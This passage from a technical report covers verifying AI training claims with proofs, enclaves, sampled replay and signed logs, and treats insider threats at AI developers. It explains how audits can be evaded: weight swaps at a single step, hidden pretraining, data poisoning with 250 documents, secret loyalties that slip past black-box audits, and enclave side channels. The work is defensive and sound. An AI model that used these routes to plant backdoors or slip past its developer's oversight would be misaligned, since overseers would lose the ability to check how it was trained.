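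The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them, which links the written description to an actual computation. During the run, the developer's GPUs compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a hash chain. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link and then reveals the seed. The auditor withholds the seed until then because a developer who knew it earlier could put false values in places that would not be checked.

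To answer a challenge, the developer reloads the stored weights for the chosen step, repeats the step on a GPU, and feeds the results to a public proof program. The program checks that the results match the roots from the original run and then recomputes the chosen entries. The auditor receives a short proof and never sees the weights or the data.

Earlier proofs first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they cover a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU normally performs. GPUs train with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the result. In the 16-bit format BF16, 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256 when added from left to right, because 257 rounds back to 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPUs keep their running totals in a longer format, where the errors are smaller but still depend on the order.

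The usual sumcheck protocol needs exact algebra, so it would reject honestly computed results that contain rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and check every multiplication, addition and rounding that went into a chosen entry of the product. Checking every entry this way would take far too much computation. Their estimates imply that 1,024 GPUs would need about 14 hours to prove a single large matrix multiplication in full.

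They estimate that the scheme would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. The developer has to force its GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order so that they can repeat a step exactly. The team measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% from this, but only for a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. The rest of the overhead is an estimate, and the timetable depends on progress with 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover runs spread over several data centres, reinforcement learning, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They concede that the last two are increasingly important to the most capable systems.

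According to the paper, one open problem is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Kaizen's model was an image classifier, VeriLoRA updates only its added matrices, and both use whole-number arithmetic. An earlier passage in the paper describes the problem too broadly, saying that nobody has demonstrated such a proof with a million parameters or more, when Kaizen did so with 10 million. The team aims to prove backpropagation for a language-model architecture that has at least a million weights, with gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. They call this the riskiest part of the plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

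### What random checks miss

If a developer falsifies a fraction f of the entries in a matrix, k random checks all miss the false entries with probability (1 − f)^k. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend 4,605 checks, because 0.99^4605 is about 10^-20. That makes a change to 1% of the entries practically certain to come to light, but the odds fall quickly for smaller changes:

| Share of entries changed | Chance that 4,605 checks catch it | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
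|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 − 10^-20 | About 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | About 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.5% | About 460,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.46% | About 4.6 million |

A typical matrix product in the Llama example has about 34 million entries, so one in a million is about 34 entries. If that many were changed, later steps would compute correctly from the altered values, and every check on those steps would pass. A sumcheck proof avoids this weakness because it covers the whole sum, so it is as likely to catch one false entry as a million.

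Altering 34 numbers would not help a developer hide computation, but it might help someone tamper with the model's behaviour if the changes were large and well placed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the smallest change an attacker could exploit is still an open question. When a check does find a mismatch, the cause may be unclear, because a single value corrupted by a faulty chip looks the same as a deliberate change. They estimate that faulty chips would silently corrupt between 100 and 1,000 values in a run of this size. An auditor that treats every mismatch as fraud will therefore accuse honest developers, but one that excuses a few may miss deliberate changes.

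The auditor also checks only a sample of the steps, say 1,000 out of 100,000. If 1% of the steps are false, it has about a 0.004% chance of missing them all. If just one step is false, it has a 99% chance of missing it.

Sampling works very well against bulk cheating. A developer who secretly trains on twice the committed data has to use undeclared examples in half the steps, and seven random checks of the inputs will expose this with 99% probability. The paper makes similar arguments about models that are larger than declared. But these arguments assume that the hidden training is spread through the declared run. A developer could instead train a model elsewhere and, at one step, substitute its weights for the ones the update rule gives. That step could conceal any amount of computation, even if every other step were genuine. The auditor would have a 1% chance of finding it, which might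 not deter even a covert adversary with much to gain.

Checking every step would be too expensive. A sampled check of one full step would cost about $14,000 by the paper's estimate, so checking all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed training budget. Checking a few operations at each step might reveal a wholesale swap at lower cost, because such a swap changes nearly every weight. Each of these checks would cost an estimated $12 at most, so one per step would cost up to $1.2 million. The auditor would probably need several per step, because the cheater could move the false values to an operation the auditor didn't check.

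### Invented runs and the network tap

In this design, the developer supplies every commitment. It could invent a training run while its GPUs do something else, publish consistent commitments for that run, and answer the challenges correctly. The proofs would show that the checked pieces are consistent with one another, but not that the cluster produced them at the time claimed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore add an outside observer. When a run is spread over many servers, they constantly exchange activations (a layer's outputs), gradients and weights. The auditor installs a tap that hashes this traffic on the links between servers. In a later challenge, the developer has to prove that a chosen number appears both in its own commitments and in the message that the tap recorded. An invented run would have no matching traffic. The tap also counts the exchanges, so the auditor can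 tell if the cluster performed more steps than the developer declared.

The tap might not expose a swap of weights at a single step, since the messages before and after it would match the commitments. It cannot record traffic between GPUs inside one server, and it provides no evidence about undeclared computation on a cluster without a tap. It is also not ready for use. The software that moves data between GPUs has no stable public format, so nobody yet has a reliable way to match the bytes the tap records to the numbers in the commitments.

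The verifier does not have to trust the developer's GPUs, but it still has to trust the tap. The paper's preferred tap is a physical device that the auditor owns, and the security analysis assumes that nobody tampers with it and that it does not collude with the developer. For early use, the paper suggests network cards that attest to their own software, although it describes them as weaker against attacks on firmware or the supply chain. With those cards, the verifier would again depend on a signing key inside a chip in the developer's building.

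### What a valid proof takes for granted

Even a proof of every training step leaves the verifier to take some things on trust, including where the data came from. A commitment fixes the bytes of a dataset, but does not establish that the publisher licensed a text or that an expert wrote a label. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no zero-knowledge method can verify all computations that depend on outside sources, such as human judgement or a physical experiment, but that such a method exists if the source signs each of its answers. The same remedy would suit training data. A publisher or annotator could sign each item, and the prover could show that every item has a valid signature. The verifier would then have to trust the signers instead of the developer.

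The statement may also be true but leave out training that matters. In the June 2026 design, the developer commits to its starting weights, but the basic protocol does not show that they were random. A developer could spend 10^25 operations in secret, declare the result to be its starting weights, and truthfully prove only a small run from there. The unmeasured checkpoint setting in an enclave allows the same trick. The statement could prevent this by requiring the starting weights to come from a public random seed by a fixed rule, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as a later upgrade with details still to settle. Balan and colleagues note that proofs of training normally make the procedure public, which at least lets the verifier look for such gaps. If the developer keeps the procedure secret, the verifier has to rely on the added conditions to rule them out.

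The verifier also depends on the proof software being correct. If a programmer forgets one equation, a prover may be able to insert any value at that point, and the false proof would look the same as a sound one. Mistakes are easy to make because the equations have to reproduce each GPU model's rounding exactly. Some proof systems also need a one-time setup that creates a secret, and anyone who keeps that secret can forge proofs, much as the holder of a stolen attestation key can forge reports. VeriLoRA and *zkLLMPoT* use a type of commitment that needs no such secret.

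Finally, the proof ends with a commitment to the final weights, but the developer may offer its customers a different model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compare them with the commitment. If it offers the model only as an online service, it would have to prove that each answer came from the committed weights. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, an earlier system for such proofs, needs almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over a prompt, which is too slow to prove every reply in a live chat. They also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, which would be fast enough for conversation, but the only source is an unreviewed company blog post. Until someone confirms that speed, a verifier can ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers, as long as the developer commits to every answer before it learns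 which ones it must prove.

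## Which secrets each tool protects, and from whom

A developer who offers evidence for a training claim usually wants to keep most of the run private. The weights may have cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and the dataset may contain licensed text or medical records. The developer may also want to hide the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the model's layers) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the batch size and how far each step moves the weights).

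Suppose the developer of the example model rents its machines from a cloud company, runs either the enclave or the prover there, and doesn't release the finished model. The table shows what other parties could learn if the tool works as designed.

| Secret | Tool | Cloud operator | Verifier | Public | Rival developer | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Enclave | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden unless it breaks the enclave |
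| | Proof | Exposed | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden unless it runs the cloud | Hidden unless it gets into the cloud |
| Training data | Enclave | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden unless it breaks the enclave |
| | Proof | Exposed | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden unless it runs the cloud | Hidden unless it gets into the cloud |
| Architecture | Enclave | Partly hidden | Usually exposed | Hidden | Partly hidden if it runs the cloud | Hidden unless it breaks the enclave |
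| | Proof | Exposed | Usually exposed | Exposed if the proof is public | Exposed if the proof is public | Exposed if the proof is public |
| Hyperparameters | Enclave | Mostly hidden | Usually exposed | Hidden | Mostly hidden if it runs the cloud | Hidden unless it breaks the enclave |
| | Proof | Exposed | Usually exposed | Exposed if the proof is public | Exposed if the proof is public | Exposed if the proof is public |
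| Personal data | Enclave | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden unless it breaks the enclave |
| | Proof | Exposed | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden unless it runs the cloud | Hidden unless it gets into the cloud |

The tools differ most in what the cloud operator can see, and this affects two other columns. A rival may own the cloud, since Google, for example, both rents out servers and trains its own models. A foreign state that steals an administrator's password could copy everything a prover holds there, but to read an enclave it would also need a flaw in the chip or physical access to the machine. (It could also record encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later.)

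The rows for training data and personal data are the same because both tools treat a medical record like a web page. However, a developer can choose to publish its own secrets but not a patient's.

### Hiding from the host, and hiding from the verifier

A prover has to read the secrets it proves things about. In the sumcheck protocol, the prover's first message is a sum over perhaps a billion products of weights and other private values, so the machine that computes it needs all of those values in readable form. *zkComposer* (2026), a system for proving a model's answers, includes the weights in the private witness, the data that only the prover has. This protects the developer's weights if the developer owns the machine that runs the prover, but not if a cloud company does.

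Lee, António and Khan (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, say that users must send their data in plain text to whoever generates the proof. They were writing for Atoma Network, which builds its service on enclaves and so has an interest in stressing this weakness, but the designers of proof systems agree. *NanoZK* calls its guarantee "verifier-facing privacy" and leaves hiding a user's input from the provider to other methods. One is homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges that method too immature even for running large models, and training them takes far more computation.

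The developer can't solve this problem by moving only the prover to its own office, because the cloud company would already have seen the weights during training. The developer could instead run both the training and the prover inside an enclave. If someone broke the enclave, the secrets would be exposed but the proof would still be sound. However, the developer would have to pay for both tools, and proofs are already expensive.

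*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPUs can't compute on encrypted data, so an enclave has to extend its protection to them. NVIDIA's design therefore decrypts the data only inside the GPU. A developer with older GPUs doesn't have this option. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which an enclave on the CPU keeps the optimizer's state and sends the heavy gradient calculations to an unprotected GPU. The enclave then repeats a random few of those calculations to check them. It can catch a GPU that returns false gradients, but it can't stop the GPU's operator from reading the training examples.

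### Pooling secrets

Enclaves can also help two parties who distrust each other. Suppose a hospital has patient records and the developer has a model, which neither will show the other. They agree on a training program and load it into an enclave. Each checks the attestation, then sends the enclave the key to its own encrypted files. The program trains the model on the records and releases only what both have agreed to. Gu and colleagues mention this kind of joint work as a use for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for running finished models on several parties' private inputs, with evidence that many verifiers can check and separate components to protect sensitive inputs.

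A zero-knowledge proof is less useful here, because an ordinary prover would need both the records and the weights. One party would have to give its secret to the other, or both would have to trust a third party with both secrets. Multiparty computation, which splits a calculation among several machines so that none sees all the data, could in principle replace the single prover, but it would add to the overhead.

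An enclave can hide weights even from the company that trained them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest doing this from the start of training for models with dangerous capabilities, so that nobody at the company can copy the weights directly. They draw on RAND's advice to use enclaves at its two highest security levels, for models that the most capable state attackers would want to steal. RAND requires those enclaves to protect against physical attacks, but Intel and AMD say their current server processors don't fully provide that protection.

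### What a failure exposes

An enclave failure can harm both the verifier and the developer. Gu and colleagues point out that the protected virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives them, and has full control of the GPU's settings. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine could therefore copy the weights and change the count of operations. A dishonest developer who breaks into its own enclave already has the weights and wants to falsify the count, while a dishonest cloud operator wants the weights and normally has no reason to falsify the count.

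Proof systems treat false proofs and leaked weights as separate failures. *zkLLMPoT*, for example, requires soundness against a trainer who may break any rule, and zero knowledge against an auditor who follows the procedure but tries to learn the weights from it. If a missing equation lets a dishonest trainer prove something false, the auditor still learns nothing about the weights, because the random numbers that mask the prover's messages don't depend on that equation. Conversely, a prover with a faulty source of random numbers could reveal its weights and still be unable to prove anything false.

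A developer who relies on a proof risks less from a soundness flaw than the verifier does. The developer may even benefit from the flaw, so the verifier has reason to commission its own review of the proof software.

### What an enclave leaks while it works

An enclave encrypts its memory but doesn't always hide which parts of memory it uses, or when. The host manages the machine's memory and can often observe this pattern. If the pattern depends on the data, the host can learn something about the data without decrypting it.

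*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a language model running in an Intel TDX virtual machine. The model saved time by skipping neurons (its individual units) that were inactive for a given word, so its pattern of memory use depended on the text. By watching which pages of memory the program used, along with its disk reads and requests for new memory, the host could reconstruct users' prompts and the model's replies almost word for word. The attacker needed a copy of the model's weights, and the experiment covered a finished model running on ordinary processors. It therefore doesn't show that a host could read a training dataset from a cluster of GPUs, but training programs that skip work in the same way have the same weakness.

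*TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) prevents memory accesses during training from revealing secret data. It makes the computation oblivious, meaning that the accesses depend only on public facts such as the size of the input. The general way to do this is to add dummy reads and writes and reshuffle the data regularly, which is very slow. *TENNOR* is designed around the training procedure, which makes it 13 to 470 times as fast as a standard general method and cut one run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. These figures compare two protected systems, so they don't show how much slower protected training is than ordinary training. The system runs on CPUs, not GPUs, and doesn't protect against attacks that measure timing or power use.

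Ordinary dense training is safer in this respect. A dense model uses nearly all its weights for every token, in the same order whatever the text, so its memory accesses mainly reveal the sizes of its matrices. The exception is the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The program normally reads only the entries for tokens that occur in the text, so the host could learn something about which tokens they are. Jo and colleagues mention an earlier attack that extracted prompts this way. When a mixture-of-experts model is spread over many servers, the amount of traffic to each one might also reveal something about the text, even if the traffic is encrypted, because different tokens use different weights.

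The table lists the architecture as only partly hidden from the host because the sizes of the matrices are part of the architecture. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed models by watching the traffic between a processor, its memory and a GPU. Encryption now makes this harder, but the host can still measure how much data passes and how long each step takes.

### Hiding the architecture from the verifier

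Both tools usually reveal the architecture to the verifier, who needs to know what calculation is being checked. With an enclave, the verifier has to read the training program to know what the measurement refers to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says a developer could use an enclave to demonstrate properties of its training to a regulator without revealing the architecture, data or weights, but that this still needs research and development on AI chips. It cites an earlier assessment that detailed checks are not yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data.

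One solution would be a general training program that reads the architecture from a private file, counts the operations itself, and signs a commitment to the file. The verifier would read only this program, but would have to check that it counts correctly for any file the developer might supply, which is harder than checking one fixed model.

A verifier can work out a model's architecture from the list of checks in a proof, because each matrix multiplication needs its own sumcheck and the number of rounds depends on the size of the matrices. In *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the lack of a compact way to commit to a whole network.

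*Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for hiding the architecture of convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images. Earlier proofs for these networks revealed the number and order of the layers, the connections that skip layers, and the size and spacing of the filters that each layer passes over an image. The usual approach writes the calculation as a public list of equations, each of which sets the product of two sums equal to a third sum. In the new method, the prover commits to the part of the list that describes the architecture instead of publishing it. The prover must then show separately that the hidden architecture is valid, meaning that it describes a real calculation in which the input determines the output. Otherwise a cheater could leave a value unconnected to the input and set it to anything.

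For a batch of 64 proofs on VGG16, an image classifier, Guo and colleagues' method for hiding the architecture took 30% longer than the best system that reveals it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a basic tension between efficiency and hiding the architecture, partly because a prover that hides it can make less use of shortcuts designed for a particular model. Guo and colleagues' result suggests that the slowdown can be modest, but they proved the outputs of image classifiers that were already trained. Nobody has shown that the method would work with a similar slowdown for training a language model.

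### The private specification in the June 2026 design

In their design for full training runs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead have the developer give the private specification to a public proof program. The program selects the right check for each operation, so the verifier runs no checks specific to the model. The auditor sees only a hash of the specification. The same program would work for a model with 10 million weights or a trillion.

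If an architecture were hashed alone, an auditor could easily guess it and check the guess against the hash, because many language models have similar designs. Here the hashed specification also contains the run's master random seed, so the auditor can't test guesses about the rest if the seed is long and stays secret.

Anyone can still work out the number of layers by counting the hashes the developer publishes at each step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that observers can infer only this number and the approximate scale, and that regulators would require developers to disclose both anyway. But a foreign competitor might find them useful.

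The claims themselves can also reveal a model's size. In this design, the limits that a developer commits to may be public, and they can cover tokens as well as operations. Anyone who knows both totals can estimate the number of weights, because training takes about six operations per weight per token. For the larger Apertus model, 6.3 × 10^24 operations divided by 6 × 15 × 10^12 tokens gives 70 billion weights. An enclave that signed both totals would reveal the same thing. A developer that wants to hide the size should claim only that the number of operations is below 10^25, and leave out the number of tokens.

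The network tap is a greater risk because it has to read the traffic between servers to hash it. A tap that secretly stored or transmitted this traffic could give the auditor much of what the proof was meant to hide, which in many clusters would include the weights. The developer could inspect the tap and control its outgoing connection, but then the auditor would need to be sure the developer hadn't altered the device.

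### Leaks through the answers

The statement that a zero-knowledge proof establishes may itself be sensitive. Suppose a hospital dataset contains one record for a patient called Anna, and an auditor knows that her diagnosis is one of 16. The auditor may ask whether particular records are in the dataset, and each yes or no answer comes with a valid zero-knowledge proof that reveals nothing else. By asking about "Anna, asthma", then "Anna, diabetes", and so on, the auditor can find the diagnosis in at most 15 questions. If it can ask whether any of a group of records is in the dataset, it can start with eight diagnoses and halve the possibilities each time, which takes only four questions.

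A query limit restricts how many questions the auditor can ask. After k yes-or-no answers, the auditor can tell apart at most 2^k possibilities. If Anna has one of 16 equally likely diagnoses, three questions about groups of records can narrow them to two. If the auditor can ask only about single records, three questions raise its chance of naming the right diagnosis from 6% to 25%.

A limit on the total number of questions protects most of a large dataset, but not any particular person in it. An auditor with 100 questions can't copy a million records, but it can learn the diagnoses of 25 patients by asking four questions about each. The limit also has to cover all auditors together, since they could share their answers.

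An auditor's questions reveal less when the auditor can predict the answers. If the developer is honest, thousands of random checks on its arithmetic will all find matching values, so the auditor learns almost nothing about the data. The auditor can also ask whether the dataset contains any of 10,000 banned documents, rather than asking about each one. If the answer is no, as it should be, the auditor learns only that none of them is there. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the developer fix some claims before training, for example that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the data. This works as long as the auditor can't choose a classifier that flags only one person's record.

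Answers to questions about the model can also reveal its training data. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor can choose any single text and receive a proof of the model's loss on it. An unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. Proving only that the loss falls within an agreed range would reveal less. But if the auditor can repeat the test, halving the range each time, ten answers will narrow the loss to about a thousandth of the original range.

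Some claims about data need human judgement, such as whether a text is hateful. The signed answers that Chiesa and colleagues propose would let a proof cover such judgements. But the person who signs an answer has to read the text first, so the developer can hide the text from the verifier only by showing it to someone else.

Neither tool prevents leaks through the finished model once people can use it. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, cites studies in which users inferred facts about people in the training data or recovered whole training examples. He cautions that researchers define memorisation in different ways, which makes the harm hard to measure. In the example of the hospital and the developer, the enclave would keep the records secret during training, but the developer might later extract some of them from the model.

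Differentially private training reduces this danger by limiting how much each example can change the weights and by adding random noise, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Outsiders can't easily tell from a finished model whether the developer added the noise, so saying that it was added is itself a training claim that needs evidence. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, the enclave generates the noise and records evidence that the training used it.

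### When there is nothing to hide

If the weights, data and code are all public, the developer doesn't need either tool to protect them. A verifier can download everything and replay parts of the run without trusting a chip vendor or complicated proof software, and anyone with enough GPUs can repeat the check. People can also search the data for problems that no one thought to make a claim about.

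Replay is cheaper than a proof as well. In the June 2026 design's example of a $100 million run with 100,000 steps, repeating a step should cost about $1,000, compared with $14,000 for a sampled proof. Replay also checks every number in the step. But to start at a chosen step, the verifier needs the weights and the optimizer's state from just before it. For a model with 405 billion weights, each copy of the weights alone takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a developer is unlikely to publish one for every step. The verifier would normally have to replay every step between two saved checkpoints.

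Rounding is a problem for replay too, and in some arrangements, forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order slows communication between them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that when several GPUs in one server share the work of a single layer, the available settings cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. A verifier can allow for small differences instead, but a cheater could hide small changes within that allowance. Public files also don't show whether any undeclared computation took place.

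Many developers publish their weights but not their data. Anyone can confirm that the released weights match a commitment, but only someone with access to the data can replay the training. If the developer will show the data to one auditor, replay may still be the best choice. If the data includes personal records, the developer may have no legal right to show them to anyone, in which case it would need an enclave or a proof even if it had no secrets of its own.

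## Insiders at an AI developer

A company that hides its data and weights from outsiders can still show them to its own security staff, which makes training claims easier to check when the suspect is an employee. The verifier is the company, its board, or an auditor who works inside it. The cheater is an employee or a small group who alters training data, inserts a hidden behaviour, swaps one checkpoint for another, or falsifies the record of a run. The motive may be as ordinary as wanting a better score, which an engineer can get by slipping test questions into the training data. Liu and Sharma designed their replay scheme partly to expose this.

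A secret loyalty would be more serious. A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without its users or auditors knowing (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*). In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built simple examples by fine-tuning existing models to favour one party under narrow conditions. Black-box audits, which look only at a model's answers, couldn't tell these models from normal ones. According to the online post *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took.

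### Why attestation suits the company

Most employees never enter the server room, and the company can keep them out with locks, cameras and guards. Intel and AMD assume this kind of restricted access when they leave physical attacks out of their threat models. An engineer without physical access can't put a device on the memory bus. An administrator who controls the hypervisor could still try a software forgery such as BreakFAST, so the company has to require patched firmware and should give control of the hypervisor to people outside the training team.

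An insider working alone has little money but extensive access, and usually has a lot to lose. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider insider attacks moderately likely and expect the threat of prosecution to deter some of them. Such an insider is a covert adversary, so a good chance of detection may be enough to stop them. An insider recruited by a foreign intelligence service may be harder to deter and will have expert help.

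The company doesn't need to hide its weights from its own auditor, so replaying training is usually a better choice than a zero-knowledge proof. The chip vendor is rarely an adversary, since the vendor has no obvious reason to help an engineer deceive one of its customers.

An enclave also keeps the attestation key out of employees' reach, but products for attested training are immature. In August 2025, RAND's security guide listed AICert, Mithril Security's tool for tracing how a model was trained, but warned against using it in production.

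### One run, from data to release

The enclave's report covers the training program, but the company also needs signed records of what happened before and after it ran. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) says these can include hashes of the datasets, the training code and settings, software libraries, random seeds, chip type, start and end times, and a hash of the finished model. The paper uses Sigstore, a framework for signing software, to sign the records, and binds them to the hash of the model file so that nobody can attach them to a different model.

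Suppose the data team signs a dataset, the training program reads it inside an enclave, and the release team copies the finished weights to the servers that answer customers. Each record includes the hash of whatever the previous stage produced. An insider could interfere at any of these points:

| Stage | What the insider does | Do the attestation and logs catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Replaces a file after the data team has signed its hash | Yes |
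| Data intake | Adds poisoned documents before the data team signs | No |
| Filtering | Swaps the approved filter for a weaker one | Yes, if the record includes the filter's hash |
| Training code | Runs a different program from the approved one | Yes |
| Training code | Gets malicious code through review | No |
| Training | Restarts from a doctored checkpoint after a crash | Yes, if the program accepts only checkpoints it has signed |
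| Fine-tuning | Submits examples that teach a hidden behaviour | No |
| Release | Puts different weights on the servers | Yes, if the servers keep checking the hash |

The release check is the simplest, because the finished weights no longer change. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the release check regularly while the model is in use, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

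Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore their hash, so the record of the fine-tuning run has to name the parent model. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking how models were made, suggests also storing fingerprints of the models, which could show that two models are related even though their hashes differ.

### Poisoned data with a valid signature

If an insider adds poisoned documents before the data team hashes the training data, those documents get a valid signature. A small number may be enough to compromise a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents gave models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

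They also do the calculation for a much larger model, assuming that an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an outsider would have to plant about 250,000 documents on the web, or about 287 million tokens, which would still be only 0.0003% of the training data. An insider who could add documents after the filter would need only the original 250.

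Fine-tuning data is an even better target. It is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet it less carefully than web text. Inspecting the data may not reveal poisoned examples. They describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to remove them even after being told exactly how the attack worked.

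A zero-knowledge proof would not detect the same poison either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* treats provenance records and proofs as complementary, with the records establishing which datasets were eligible and the proofs showing which batches the trainer used. If an eligible dataset contains poison, the records and proofs will both be correct, but the model will still have the backdoor.

The company therefore has to look for poison directly. Unlike an outside verifier, it can examine the weights, and Banerjee and Aarne say that doing so can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss. It can also plant known bad samples to see whether the filters still remove them, and divide knowledge of the filters among several teams so that no one person knows how to get past them all. Dividing the knowledge slows the work down and may make the filters worse.

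Signed records are still useful after an attack. If someone discovers a backdoor a year later, investigators can use the records to find out which dataset contained it and who approved that dataset. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering dataset hashes in an append-only log before training starts, so that nobody can alter the record afterwards. An insider who knows their name will stay in the log also has more reason not to plant a backdoor.

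### Builds, approvals and keys

An insider may add malicious code to a training program by hiding it in the source code, or by leaving the source clean and tampering with the tools that turn it into a working program. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists these tools among the weak points that current security methods don't adequately cover.

A reproducible build can reveal tampered tools because it produces the same file, byte for byte, whoever compiles the source code. Programmers first have to remove accidental differences, such as the time of compilation, which many tools write into the file. A security engineer can then build the program on a separate machine and compare hashes, which will differ if an insider has altered the original build server. The comparison can't detect malicious lines in the source code, because both machines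 will build the same program from them.

Someone has to read the source to catch a malicious change, and two-person approval gives at least one other employee the chance to do so. The system blocks a change until a second person has signed it. Banerjee and Aarne want this rule for datasets, filters and the release of a model, along with an independent check that the released model matches an approved checkpoint. A lone insider must then either deceive a colleague or recruit one, and a colleague who refuses may report them. But a tired reviewer can approve a thousand lines without understanding them, and the signature doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the change.

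The training team should not have access to the keys that sign the records, because an engineer with access could falsify a log and sign it again. The company can keep the keys in a separate device that the security team runs and that signs only after two approvals. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that applies the same separation by running the training, hashing the data and the model, and signing the result itself. For safety, the platform runs only workflows its designers have approved in advance, which so far cover simple classification and regression. Researchers at a large developer couldn't work this way because they change their training code constantly. The designers suggest that enclaves could later let users run a wider range of code.

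A stolen key does less damage if keys are replaced often. In Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system, each key signs one step, and a one-way hash of that key produces the next. A thief can use a stolen key to forge later records but not earlier ones, because the hash can't be reversed. The company should also regularly send the latest hash in the log to someone outside the training team, such as a board member. An insider who rewrote the log would then have to explain why it no longer matched the hashes already sent.

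### Training Witnesses

Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma, 2026) goes further than an ordinary log because it tests whether the logged steps really happened. At every step, the system records a fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the optimizer's state and the data, then does the same for the new weights and state. It derives a random number from this record only after recording the new weights and state. In 1% of cases, the number triggers a replay, in which the system repeats the step with the declared update rule and compares the results.

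Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix θ by a narrow fixed matrix Q and hashes the product θQ. If Q has l columns, a cheater who changes a row of θ must alter at least l + 1 of that row's entries to keep the product, and therefore the hash, the same.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The largest, which they split across two GPUs, had a slowdown of at most 19% and needed up to 11% more memory. They describe their system as the first to attest the training of a billion-weight language model with practical overhead. Large developers train models hundreds of times bigger on thousands of GPUs, and nobody has shown that the overhead stays this low at that scale.

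In experiments, the system caught false data almost every time, but the false data was spread evenly through the run. If the system replays 1% of steps, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 500 false steps. Like the sampled checks in the June 2026 design, though, it would probably miss weights swapped at a single step. The company could replay more steps, which would take more compute, or run the training in an enclave to stop the insider from reaching the weights in memory.

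The mathematical guarantee is also weak for small, targeted changes. A replay checks the fingerprint, the optimizer's state and one randomly chosen weight, so a change that preserves the fingerprint and touches few weights would almost certainly escape detection. Liu and Sharma searched for harmful changes of this kind in a 100-million-weight model. Every altered model they report still failed the fingerprint check, but an insider who searched harder might find one that passes.

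The fast version also relies on the trainer being unable to copy or alter the obfuscated program that signs the records. That is a strong assumption when a skilled engineer may have the program on their own machine for months. Parts of the checking code also run in the same Python process as the trainer's code, and the paper describes the protection against interference there as "best-effort". Its stricter alternative is a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a program correctly, but this would be slower. A company could instead try running the signing program in an enclave that the security team manages.

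Inside a company, the verifier must also have the true starting weights, because the system doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in them. For a fine-tuning run, the company should check that the starting weights match the signed result of the previous run. In the security proof, an abandoned run also counts as a failure. Otherwise, a cheater could keep restarting until the random checks missed every false step. Large runs often crash and roll back, as Apertus's did, so the company would need a way to tell an honest restart from a cheater's retry.

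### AI agents as insiders

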